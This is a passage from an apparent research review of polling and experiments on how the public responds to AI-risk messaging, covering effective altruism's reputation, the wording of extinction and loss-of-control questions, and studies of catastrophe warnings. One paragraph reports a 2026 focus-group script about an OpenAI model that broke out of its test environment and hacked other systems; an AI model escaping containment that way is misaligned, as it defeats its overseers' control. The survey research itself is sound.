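Some members objected to choosing words by popularity. One argued that "the most good" is a worse ideal than "doing good better", whatever strangers think of it, and another recalled that the milder phrase was partly meant to stop committed members from burning themselves out. Moss answered that the Centre had already judged all the candidate taglines to be accurate, so picking the more appealing one did little harm. This is a fair defence for a tagline, which only has to keep people reading, but it would be weaker for the choice between "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", because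 those terms refer to different sets of dangers.

Since every version named effective altruism, the survey can't show whether the name itself attracts or repels anyone.

### Whether low ratings are a sign of stigma

The term longtermism can't carry a stigma from Bankman-Fried among people who have never heard of it. In early 2025, fewer Americans claimed to know the term than claimed to know a made-up phrase.

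A few people do know it, and they might dislike it intensely. Suppose that 5% of the British sample knew longtermism, that all of them gave it the lowest possible rating of 1, and that they would otherwise have rated it at 5.65, like effective giving. This would lower the average by

0.05 × (5.65 − 1) = 0.23 points.

The gap between effective giving and longtermism was 0.9 points. For a bad reputation to explain all of it, about 19% of British adults would have to know of longtermism and loathe it. No survey has measured awareness in Britain. It may be higher than in America because the movement began in Oxford, but it is very unlikely to be 19%. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, a bad reputation explains about a quarter of the gap, and a realistic share would be close to zero.

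Respondents can still react to what the words bring to mind on the spot. Rethink Priorities suggested that "longtermism" may put people off because its meaning is unclear, or because an "-ism" sounds like an ideology. Anyone who dislikes the word for the second reason is reacting to its ending, not to its meaning or to anything longtermists have done.

Many people chose the neutral answer until they saw a description, which is good evidence that unclear meaning weakens names in general. But it doesn't fully explain the reaction to longtermism, which stayed unpopular after people had read what it meant. There is weaker evidence that the "-ism" ending puts people off. The British rated "effective altruism", which has the same ending, about as highly as climate change action. But most people already know altruism as a virtue, so the ending may bother them less in that case.

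Longtermism probably did badly mainly because of its focus on the far future. That explains why the description did badly even without the name, and why "long-term risk" could do well in 2022, since that phrase refers to a danger without implying that distant generations should be near the top of anyone's moral priorities. One reader found the result contradictory, because many global catastrophes would also have their worst effects in the long run. The researchers pointed out that preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war also helps people alive now, which may be what most people care about. Their description of catastrophic risks was also more concrete than their description of longtermism, and the studies can't show which difference mattered more.

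Researchers could cheaply test what drives people's ratings of longtermism by giving several groups the same description with one change in each, such as referring to the next two generations instead of thousands of years, leaving out the claim about moral priorities, or adding nuclear war and pandemics as examples. They could also ask people to explain their ratings. Rethink Priorities collected written comments on these terms and had a draft report on them in March 2025, according to Manifund, but it doesn't appear to have published the report. Those comments would show whether anyone mentioned billionaires, cults or crypto.

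The same American test included effective altruism, described with and without its name, and Rethink Priorities reports no sign that adding the name made the description less popular. This is reassuring about how people who don't know the movement react to its name, but it is little evidence of how FTX affected its reputation. At the awareness rates in Pulse, only about 7 to 14 of the 710 people who saw names with descriptions would have known the movement, and fewer still would have rated it, because each person saw only five of the items.

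A national sample also cannot show whether "longtermism" carries a stigma among journalists, congressional staff and AI researchers, who may have seen the word in criticism by people such as Gebru and Torres.

### Effective altruism's name on a warning or a candidate

These tests all measure what people think of a name. FTX would weaken a warning about AI only if people discounted the warning because of who gave it, which these tests don't measure. No published experiment appears to have compared people's reactions to the same AI warning with and without a link to effective altruism.

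The closest evidence from the 2026 US midterm campaign comes from focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to show their reactions as they listened to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a first round, in July, that told people to worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had warned of it themselves. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script, which replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment and hacked others, was far more persuasive.

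This doesn't measure how much the messenger matters, because Engagious changed the sender, the evidence and other parts of the script at the same time, and used different rounds of focus groups instead of assigning people at random. Conservatives may have distrusted the three men, or may have wanted an example. The script also didn't mention effective altruism. At most, the July result shows that a famous name in the industry doesn't guarantee that people will be receptive.

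Voters in New York's 12th congressional district did see a supporter of AI safety rules linked to Bankman-Fried. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had written the RAISE Act, which makes AI companies check their models for safety and publish the results. When he ran for Congress, he became the first target of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees with money from OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. BeInCrypto and TokenPost describe a March 2026 mailing from one of its committees, Think Big, that linked Bores to Bankman-Fried's associates. According to TokenPost, Bores was one of only two state-level candidates in New York who benefited from the network of donors around Bankman-Fried. A spokesman for Leading the Future later said that Bores was in the pocket of Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruist community.

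No published poll tested this line of attack. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) reports a survey of 608 likely Democratic primary voters at the end of February, before the mailing. The questionnaire didn't mention Bankman-Fried or effective altruism. Bores had 20%, one point more than Micah Lasher. The vote shares match those that Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* attributes to a poll from Public First Action, a group on Bores's side of the argument that is partly funded by Anthropic.

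The poll is still a reason not to assume that attacks work. Leading the Future's committees had by then begun to spend heavily against Bores. City & State (2026) reported in January that Think Big had spent $326,000 on an advertisement about his work for the data company Palantir, after almost $120,000 on an earlier one, and Transformer put the network's total spending at $1.95 million by March. When the pollster asked about the tone of what people had seen, heard or read about Bores, 56% said it was mostly negative and 9% said mostly positive. Yet only 19% of voters had an unfavourable opinion of him, while 25% had a favourable one and 56% weren't sure.

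Younger and older voters also drew opposite conclusions about Bores from news of the same tone. In each group, those aged 18 to 45 and those over 65, 58% described the news as mostly negative. Yet the younger group liked him by 40% to 10%, while the older group disliked him by 26% to 15%. Perhaps younger voters knew more about him, or counted attacks from an AI group in his favor.

Bores lost the June primary to Lasher. Fortune (2026) reported that the two AI camps spent about $27 million combined, and that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in a poll of more than 6,000 people. With so many advertisements on both sides, several strong candidates and an electorate that mostly cared about other things, nobody can say how many votes, if any, the Bankman-Fried mailing lost him.

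Even if the mailing's effect were measured, it might not reflect voters' views of effective altruism. The mailing connected Bores directly to Bankman-Fried through political donations, so a voter could object to that connection without having heard of effective altruism. About one in five Americans say they know Bankman-Fried's name, which makes him much more useful in an attack than the philosophy he followed. BeInCrypto reports that Leading the Future's leaders had promised to run whatever campaign proved most effective, so the network may have tested such messages privately, which would give it some of the best evidence on the subject.

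### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle most of this by showing everyone the same short warning that people may lose control of advanced AI, and changing only the description of the person who gives it. At least four versions would be necessary:

| Sender of the warning | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| An AI researcher | The warning without any affiliation |
| An AI researcher who belongs to the effective altruism movement | The effect of the name |
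| An AI researcher who belongs to the "globally neutral advocacy" movement | The effect of an unfamiliar movement of any kind |
| The effective altruist, with a sentence saying that the movement's best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud | The effect of learning about FTX |

The invented movement is essential because people may be wary of anyone who belongs to a movement they don't know. That alone could make them trust the effective altruist less than the researcher with no affiliation. The results would suggest that something about effective altruism itself puts people off only if they also trusted the effective altruist less than someone from the invented movement.

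After reading the warning, people would say how worried they were about losing control of AI, whether they supported regulation, and how much they trusted the sender. Questions about whether they had heard of effective altruism or FTX would have to come last, so that people wouldn't guess the purpose from them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or about a sixth of a point on a typical seven-point scale, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

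2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people.

Four groups would total about 6,300 respondents, not much more than one wave of Pulse. Researchers making three comparisons would need about 2,100 per group if they corrected for the higher chance of a false positive.

With a sample this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.07 standard deviations, so a result near zero would let the researchers rule out all but a very small effect on the average listener.

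A large effect on people who already know the movement could go undetected. If 2% of the sample know it, those people would have to become five standard deviations less receptive to lower the whole sample's average by 0.1 standard deviations, which is impossible in practice. The version that names effective altruism without explaining it would therefore measure how people who don't know the movement react to its name. The version that mentions Bankman-Fried would show what could happen if many more people learned of the connection, from a mailing like Think Big's or an article like Strom's.

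Testing how people who already know effective altruism react to these terms requires a separate experiment. Detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 of them in each of two groups. To find these 800 people, researchers would have to screen about 40,000 adults from the general public. They could instead screen about 11,000 students if other campuses resemble New York University, where 7.4% of students clearly knew the movement in 2022.

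The Trump administration's attacks since September 2026 make the political side of the question more pressing, because Republicans may now react to the name quite differently from Democrats. Testing for that difference would also be more expensive. If each party made up half of the sample, detecting a 0.1 difference between the parties in the size of the effect would take about 6,300 people in each group, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 0.1.

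## How survey answers change between extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

People who warn about AI may describe the danger as human extinction, a catastrophe, or people losing control of AI systems. Polls can show which of these worries people most only if the rest of the question stays the same, and it rarely does. Pollsters have put the share of people worried about AI ending humanity at anything from 4% to 73%, largely because they asked in different ways. When YouGov repeated one question unchanged between 2023 and 2026, the results stayed between 36% and 46%.

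### The polls of 2023 and 2024

The lowest figure comes from an April 2023 poll in which Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Only 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to name the things most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years, and estimated from the answers that 9% of Britons would mention AI. A year earlier, 17% of Britons had chosen AI when YouGov let them select up to three causes from a list.

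The highest figure from this period comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, which reports that 59% of Americans agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred AI researchers and developers had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

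Other questions gave results in between. The 46% in the table comes from a YouGov survey of 20,810 US adults, and the 44% from another YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities quotes.

| What people did | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picked AI as the single likeliest cause of extinction | US, April 2023 | 4% |
| Named AI unprompted among three causes | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years | US, April 2023 | 9% |
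| Chose AI from a list, with up to three choices | Britain, 2023 | 17% |
| Called extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years | US, April 2023 | 22% |
| Called it somewhat or very likely, with no time limit | US, spring 2023 | 44% |
| Were somewhat or very concerned about it | US, April 2023 | 46% |
| Agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority | US, 2023 | 59% |

These results are consistent with one another. Someone might think that nuclear war has a 20% chance of ending humanity this century, climate change 10%, a pandemic 8% and AI 5%. They would pick nuclear war as the most likely cause, leave AI out of a list of the top three, and call extinction from AI unlikely within ten years. Yet they could be very concerned about a 5% chance that everyone dies, and would probably agree that reducing it should be a priority.

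### Why each format gives a different number

Asking people to pick the most likely cause of extinction measures how they rank AI against other causes. If everyone thought AI was the second most likely cause, 0% would pick it, however likely they thought it was to cause extinction.

Fewer Britons wrote down AI in answer to an open question than chose it from YouGov's list, and Rethink Priorities suggests two reasons. People may not think of AI until they see it, or they may think of it but worry about looking silly until seeing it listed reassures them that the answer is acceptable. The number of answers each person gave can't explain the difference. Nearly everyone asked the open question filled in all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two causes each, which should have made YouGov's percentages lower. YouGov's figure was lower for climate change, which 58%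 wrote down and 38% chose from the list.

Timing could explain part of the difference, because AI was unusually prominent in 2023. That year, YouGov reported a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The rise is better evidence of a real change in opinion than any comparison between formats.

Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people were hiding their fears. In its April 2023 poll, it asked respondents to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, since someone afraid of sounding irrational might still answer honestly about what others believe. The median guess was 13%, but only 9% of respondents said they believed this themselves. People may have slightly understated their own belief, or they may have overestimated other people's.

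Answers to likelihood questions depend on the time limit and the labels on the scale. The share who thought extinction from AI likely rose from 9% over 10 years to 22% over 50 years, and reached 44% in the poll that set no limit, though that poll also used "somewhat likely" where Rethink Priorities used "moderately likely". In another Rethink Priorities survey, Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. One person might call a 15% chance "slightly likely" and another "somewhat likely", and a pollster would count only the second as thinking extinction likely.

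The word "concerned" is even more ambiguous. Rethink Priorities notes that it could refer to how probable people think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. It therefore asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects of any kind, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Many of the 46% in YouGov's poll who said they were concerned about the end of humanity therefore probably don't worry about it much from day to day.

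The CAIS statement got the most agreement partly because it was the easiest to accept. People could agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority without believing that extinction is likely. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which researchers call acquiescence.

Experts' answers also change with the question format. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of AI risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 8th of 24 risks by the number of experts who chose it, but 20th by severity. Some of this difference arises because experts rated severity only in their own fields but could choose their top concerns from the full list.

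### The figures from 2025 and 2026

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 36% a year later (MarketingProfs). YouGov reported that the share rose after March 2025, and it was 45% in April 2026 (YouGov, 2026), close to where the series began.

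The other formats still give much lower figures. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let Americans choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 16% chose robots or AI, while 55% chose nuclear war.

The question format can change which political side looks more worried. In that poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, a difference close to the limit of sampling error. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left them fewer choices for AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports the opposite pattern on the concern question, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned in September 2026. In 2023 the figures were 42% and 45%. The year between the two polls may explain some of the contrast, but someone who saw only the list question would conclude that warnings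 of extinction appeal mainly to the right.

Answers to questions about likelihood now vary widely as well. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo News in October 2025 thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The following summer, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction from AI likely. The two polls covered different populations and came from different organisations, which may explain most of the gap. The wording may also have contributed, since "destroy humanity" perhaps sounds looser than "go extinct", as people also speak of social media destroying humanity.

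In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, and another researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. A week later, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll, says that about two thirds saw a "moderate risk". If both articles describe the same poll, many of the people counted in the 63% had chosen a fairly mild answer.

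The highest recent figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This looks like a jump of 28 points from YouGov's 45% in April. But 18% of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure, and only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among people who did give an opinion, the figures were

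45 / (45 + 22 + 16) = 54% for YouGov and 73 / (73 + 25) = 74% for Quinnipiac.

This reduces the gap to 20 points. Some of the remaining gap must come from the wording, because it is easier to believe that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race. September's warnings probably raised concern too, but the two polls can't show by how much.

The answers aren't always logically consistent. Early in 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and in April 45% were worried about AI. AI is a technology, so anyone worried about AI should have been concerned about "a technology" too, and the first figure should have been at least as high. The four-point difference is within the margin of error. Still, naming a particular danger seems to remind people of a fear that the general question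 doesn't.

A commenter on the EA Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* warns that polls about unfamiliar ideas always produce answers that are easily swayed and don't reflect real belief. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, after three years of public argument about AI, but it is still a good reason not to treat a difference of a few points between questions as a preference for one word over another.

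### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities put the CAIS statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. Two people made up 0.6% of those who disagreed, so the group must have had between about 310 and 360 people. The last column of the table multiplies each theme's share of this group by 31.2% to show how common the objection was among everyone asked.

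| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

The most common objection, that other priorities are more important, arises partly because the statement prompts people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many rejected the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Some of them might still have supported action on AI if the statement hadn't mentioned the other risks. But people also brought up causes that weren't in the statement, above all climate change. Among younger objectors, 43.3% raised this objection, compared with 27.8% of older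 ones.

The people who said AI isn't a threat yet often treated this as enough reason not to worry now. One complained that Siri couldn't even take dictation reliably, and took this as a sign that dangerous AI was far off. These comments are from 2023, and this objection has probably weakened more than the others as AI systems have improved.

The 23.4% who denied that AI would cause extinction matter most for the choice of words. Some of them accepted that AI was dangerous in other ways, such as governments using it against their own people. A warning of catastrophe might persuade them when a warning of extinction would not. They made up about 7% of everyone asked, so persuading all of them would raise agreement by only about seven points. Dropping "extinction" could also lose the support of some people who had agreed because the stakes were so high.

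People would object to a warning about loss of control for a different reason. Those who trusted that AI would stay under control said that it can only do what humans program it to do, that companies already filter its answers, or that someone could always switch it off. They were only 3% of everyone asked, but the statement they were judging didn't mention control. If it had, many more people would probably have raised this objection, as happened with nuclear war when the wording mentioned it. The 23.4% and the 8.8% therefore can't show that loss of control is the more believable danger.

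### "Safe" AI against the extinction of humanity

Rethink Priorities came closer to testing the word "extinction" in the first study of its 2024 report, which also compared longtermism with other terms. About 1,400 US adults used a seven-point scale to rate how much they liked or disliked a movement that promotes giving resources to each of eight causes. For each cause, Rethink Priorities randomly showed each person either a "moderate" description or one it expected to be more controversial, so about 700 people saw each version.

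The moderate version for AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial version described working to prevent "possible threats" from advanced AI that "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less. The difference was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, and absent for climate change and pandemic preparedness. The report puts AI in neither group, so the difference for AI was presumably in between.

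Even a precise figure for AI wouldn't isolate the effect of "extinction", because the two versions also differ in other ways. One focuses on safety and the other on threats. Only the moderate version says how the movement would pursue its goal, and it mentions regulation, which some people dislike on principle. If mentioning extinction lowered the average rating by 0.3 points and mentioning regulation lowered it by 0.1, the study would find a gap of only 0.2 points and understate the effect of "extinction". If people like regulation of AI, as most polls suggest, the study would overstate the effect instead. Rethink Priorities says it can't tell whether people dislike references to extinction, find a description too radical, or object to something else.

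The controversial description of pandemics included a warning that disastrous ones, including manmade ones, "could threaten the destruction of humanity". People liked it about as much as the moderate description, so mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggests that after Covid-19 such a warning may no longer have sounded alarmist. If that is right, the effect of the word "extinction" on people's view of AI safety could change as the danger becomes more familiar, and a test from 2024 may already be out of date.

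The study also measured how much people liked a movement, which is different from how worried they were. Someone could find talk of extinction unpleasant and still become more worried after hearing it.

### Polls on loss of control

The October 2025 Yahoo News poll is the best available comparison between extinction and loss of control, because the same people answered both questions on the same scale. 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. The ten-point difference is too large to be sampling error in a poll of this size.

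However, 61% of the same sample thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", according to Android Central. If everyone rated all the statements, at least 24% (61 + 63 − 100) thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would become too advanced to control. At least 14% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity without ever surpassing human intelligence. Someone could consistently hold these views, because a system can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. But acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is a simpler explanation for much of the overlap, and it would inflate all three percentages.

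The gap is much wider in YouGov's April 2026 survey, where 80% were very or somewhat concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", compared with 45% for the end of the human race. But all 15 possible harms on the list that included human oversight worried more people than extinction did, so the gap doesn't show that losing control is especially worrying. Deepfakes and the erosion of privacy each concerned 81%, the replacement of human jobs 76%, and the reinforcement of social biases, the least worrying harm on the list, 65%. Extinction was also a separate question, so people didn't judge it alongside the others.

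A person can expect loss of control without expecting extinction, or extinction without loss of control, so a difference between the two percentages may reflect a considered opinion about the facts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that losing control of AI wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in ways that are almost impossible to reverse without bringing down the internet. People could also cause a catastrophe while fully in control of AI, by using it to do deliberate harm.

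None of these polls reports an answer about "catastrophe" on the same scale as answers about extinction and loss of control. Rethink Priorities compared "existential" with "global catastrophic" risk reduction and found no clear difference once people had read a description. But both terms were names for a field covering many dangers, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

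### What people may mean by control

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. A respondent who has never read about the subject could reasonably understand the phrase differently. A decline of human oversight might make them think of an insurer whose software rejects claims that nobody reads, or an employer who lets an algorithm sift job applications. In both cases the company can still switch the system off, but the people affected have no control over it.

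In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some people who say they fear losing control of AI may therefore mean that the wrong people control it. They would probably support rules for AI companies, but they might see little point in research on making AI systems easier to correct.

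Loss of control can also mean losing control over one's own life. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analyses posts by chatbot users and groups some of them under "Autonomy and Sense of Control". Prominent words in this group include "control", "extinction" and "threat". One user was "genuinely terrified" after listening to experts discuss AI risk, and others imagined living under total technological domination. The researchers chose the category, and people who post about their fears aren't typical users. Still, the posts show that some people don't distinguish between losing control over their own lives, humanity losing control of AI, and extinction.

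Everyday concerns may also affect the answers. In YouGov's 2023 *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, 18% of Britons said they thought first of the risk to humanity's survival when AI came up, while 50% thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. The second group may take a question about losing control of AI to be about work.

Pollsters could cheaply find out what people think losing control of AI means by asking them to describe it straight after the survey question. Even a few hundred answers would show whether most people imagine a system that resists being switched off, a powerful company or a lost job.

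### A clean comparison of the three warnings

No published experiment appears to compare survey answers about extinction, catastrophe and loss of control while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants answered questions, including some about humans losing control to AI, before and after reading briefing packets that described AI in more or less human-like language. This tests whether the description of AI changes people's fear of losing control, but the wording of the danger stays the same.

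How pollsters describe AI may matter as much as what they call the danger. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Its survey offered more answer options and used a different sample, but Rethink Priorities also suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile. A test of how different names for the danger affect answers should therefore describe AI identically in every version of the question.

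The simplest design would show one group a sentence such as "Some researchers warn that advanced AI could lead to human extinction within the next 50 years." A second group would read "a global catastrophe" in place of "human extinction", and a third "humans losing control of AI". Everyone would then say how worried they were and whether they supported mandatory safety testing. After that, they would rate how likely and how bad the outcome would be, and describe what they had imagined.

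Separate ratings of likelihood and badness are important because people might find extinction the worst outcome but the hardest to believe, and loss of control easy to believe but not obviously terrible. The two warnings could then cause the same amount of worry for different reasons. An advocate would need to make the warning about extinction more credible and explain why loss of control is dangerous.

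This experiment would measure the effect of the whole claim, since the three phrases don't mean the same thing. To measure the effect of the words alone, researchers would need a second experiment in which everyone reads the same scenario and only the headline changes. The scenario could describe AI systems that their makers can no longer stop and that eventually kill everyone on Earth, which counts as extinction, a catastrophe and a loss of control. If responses to the three warnings differed in the first experiment but not in the second, people would be responding to the content of the warnings, and a speaker couldn't gain support by choosing a different label for the same danger.

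If about half of people were worried, detecting a five-point difference between any two of the three groups would take roughly 2,100 people per group, or about 6,300 per experiment, allowing for the three comparisons. About 520 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a ten-point difference like the one in the Yahoo News poll.

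## Experiments that show people warnings of AI catastrophe

Polls measure how worried people are about AI, but testing whether a warning made them worried takes an experiment, in which researchers show the warning to some people and compare their answers with those of people who didn't see it. In the experiments published so far, warnings of AI catastrophe have generally made people rate the danger somewhat higher, and they haven't consistently made people care less about AI's present harms. But researchers took nearly all of these measurements within minutes of the warning, and they mostly measured people's beliefs and collected very little data on their behavior.

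### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics think that warnings of extinction do harm even when people believe them. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that everyone should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. According to what researchers call the distraction hypothesis, public attention is limited, so stories about machines ending humanity crowd out stories about biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Some critics add that this suits technology companies, which would rather discuss speculative dangers than the faults of their current products.

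The claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms could be true of individuals, who might care less about those harms after reading the warnings, or of institutions, which might move money and regulators' time from one problem to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers more than one version of the institutional argument. One holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from present harms. For that to be right, the hype must exist, the talk must have caused it, and the hype must draw attention away from those harms. It is doubtful that the talk caused the hype, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. The paper takes another version more seriously, in which executives oppose regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

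A survey experiment can test only the claim about individuals, and that claim now has a large test.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from the online platform Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender but not representative of either country. The researchers preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand so that they couldn't later choose whichever result looked best.

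Each study randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic risk, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't be mistaken for differences in content.

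The first study measured what the researchers call capability by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. They later decided that this question mixed up how probable an outcome is with how serious it would be, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

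The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed people's average ratings:

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
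| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The *p*-values in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests. The researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, three or four would still be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

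Reading the headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms would have fallen. Instead, six of the seven estimates are increases, though only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. Perhaps reading about one danger from AI makes the others more believable.

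The exception is the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points. The distraction hypothesis predicts this fall, which only just missed significance after adjustment. In the larger third study, the same rating rose slightly. The unadjusted *p*-values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points in each study, so the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The difference might arise because half of the second sample was British, or because people in that study rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. But with so many comparisons, one odd result isn't surprising. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2.

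The third study could still have missed a small fall in the ratings of immediate harms. The 95% intervals for all three ratings, calculated from the study's *p*-values, extend no lower than about −0.2 on the ten-point scales, so any distracting effect of the headlines was at most about a fifth of a point.

Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and they rated the two about equal in impact.

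### What the result leaves open

The control group read nothing, so these estimates measure the effect of adding a warning of catastrophe to what people already know. But an editor with room for one story may run one about extinction instead of one about biased software. Comparing the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to measuring what is lost when one story replaces the other.

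Ratings are also a lenient test of whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from other dangers, because someone can give every danger an eight out of ten without saying which matters most. Hoes and Gilardi did have people rank the risks in the first two studies, but the published article bases its conclusion on the ratings.

Institutions may respond differently from readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented social and environmental harms. Testing for distraction in institutions would require studying budgets and legislative agendas.

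In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her claim is a little weaker than the article's title, and it is a fair reading of the evidence.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of both

Another experiment compared warnings with different tones. A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles on AI risk. All three said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful version discussed only the risks, the hopeful one focused on promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

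The fearful article raised people's estimate of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave the highest answer, "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest answer. If the groups were equal in size, about 27 readers of the fearful article gave the highest answer, compared with about six people in the control group. Most readers of the fearful article still gave an answer between the two extremes.

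On policy, however, all three groups of readers showed more support than the control group did for having a federal agency regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles weren't significant. With about 300 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.23 standard deviations or more, so one tone may still raise support moderately more than another.

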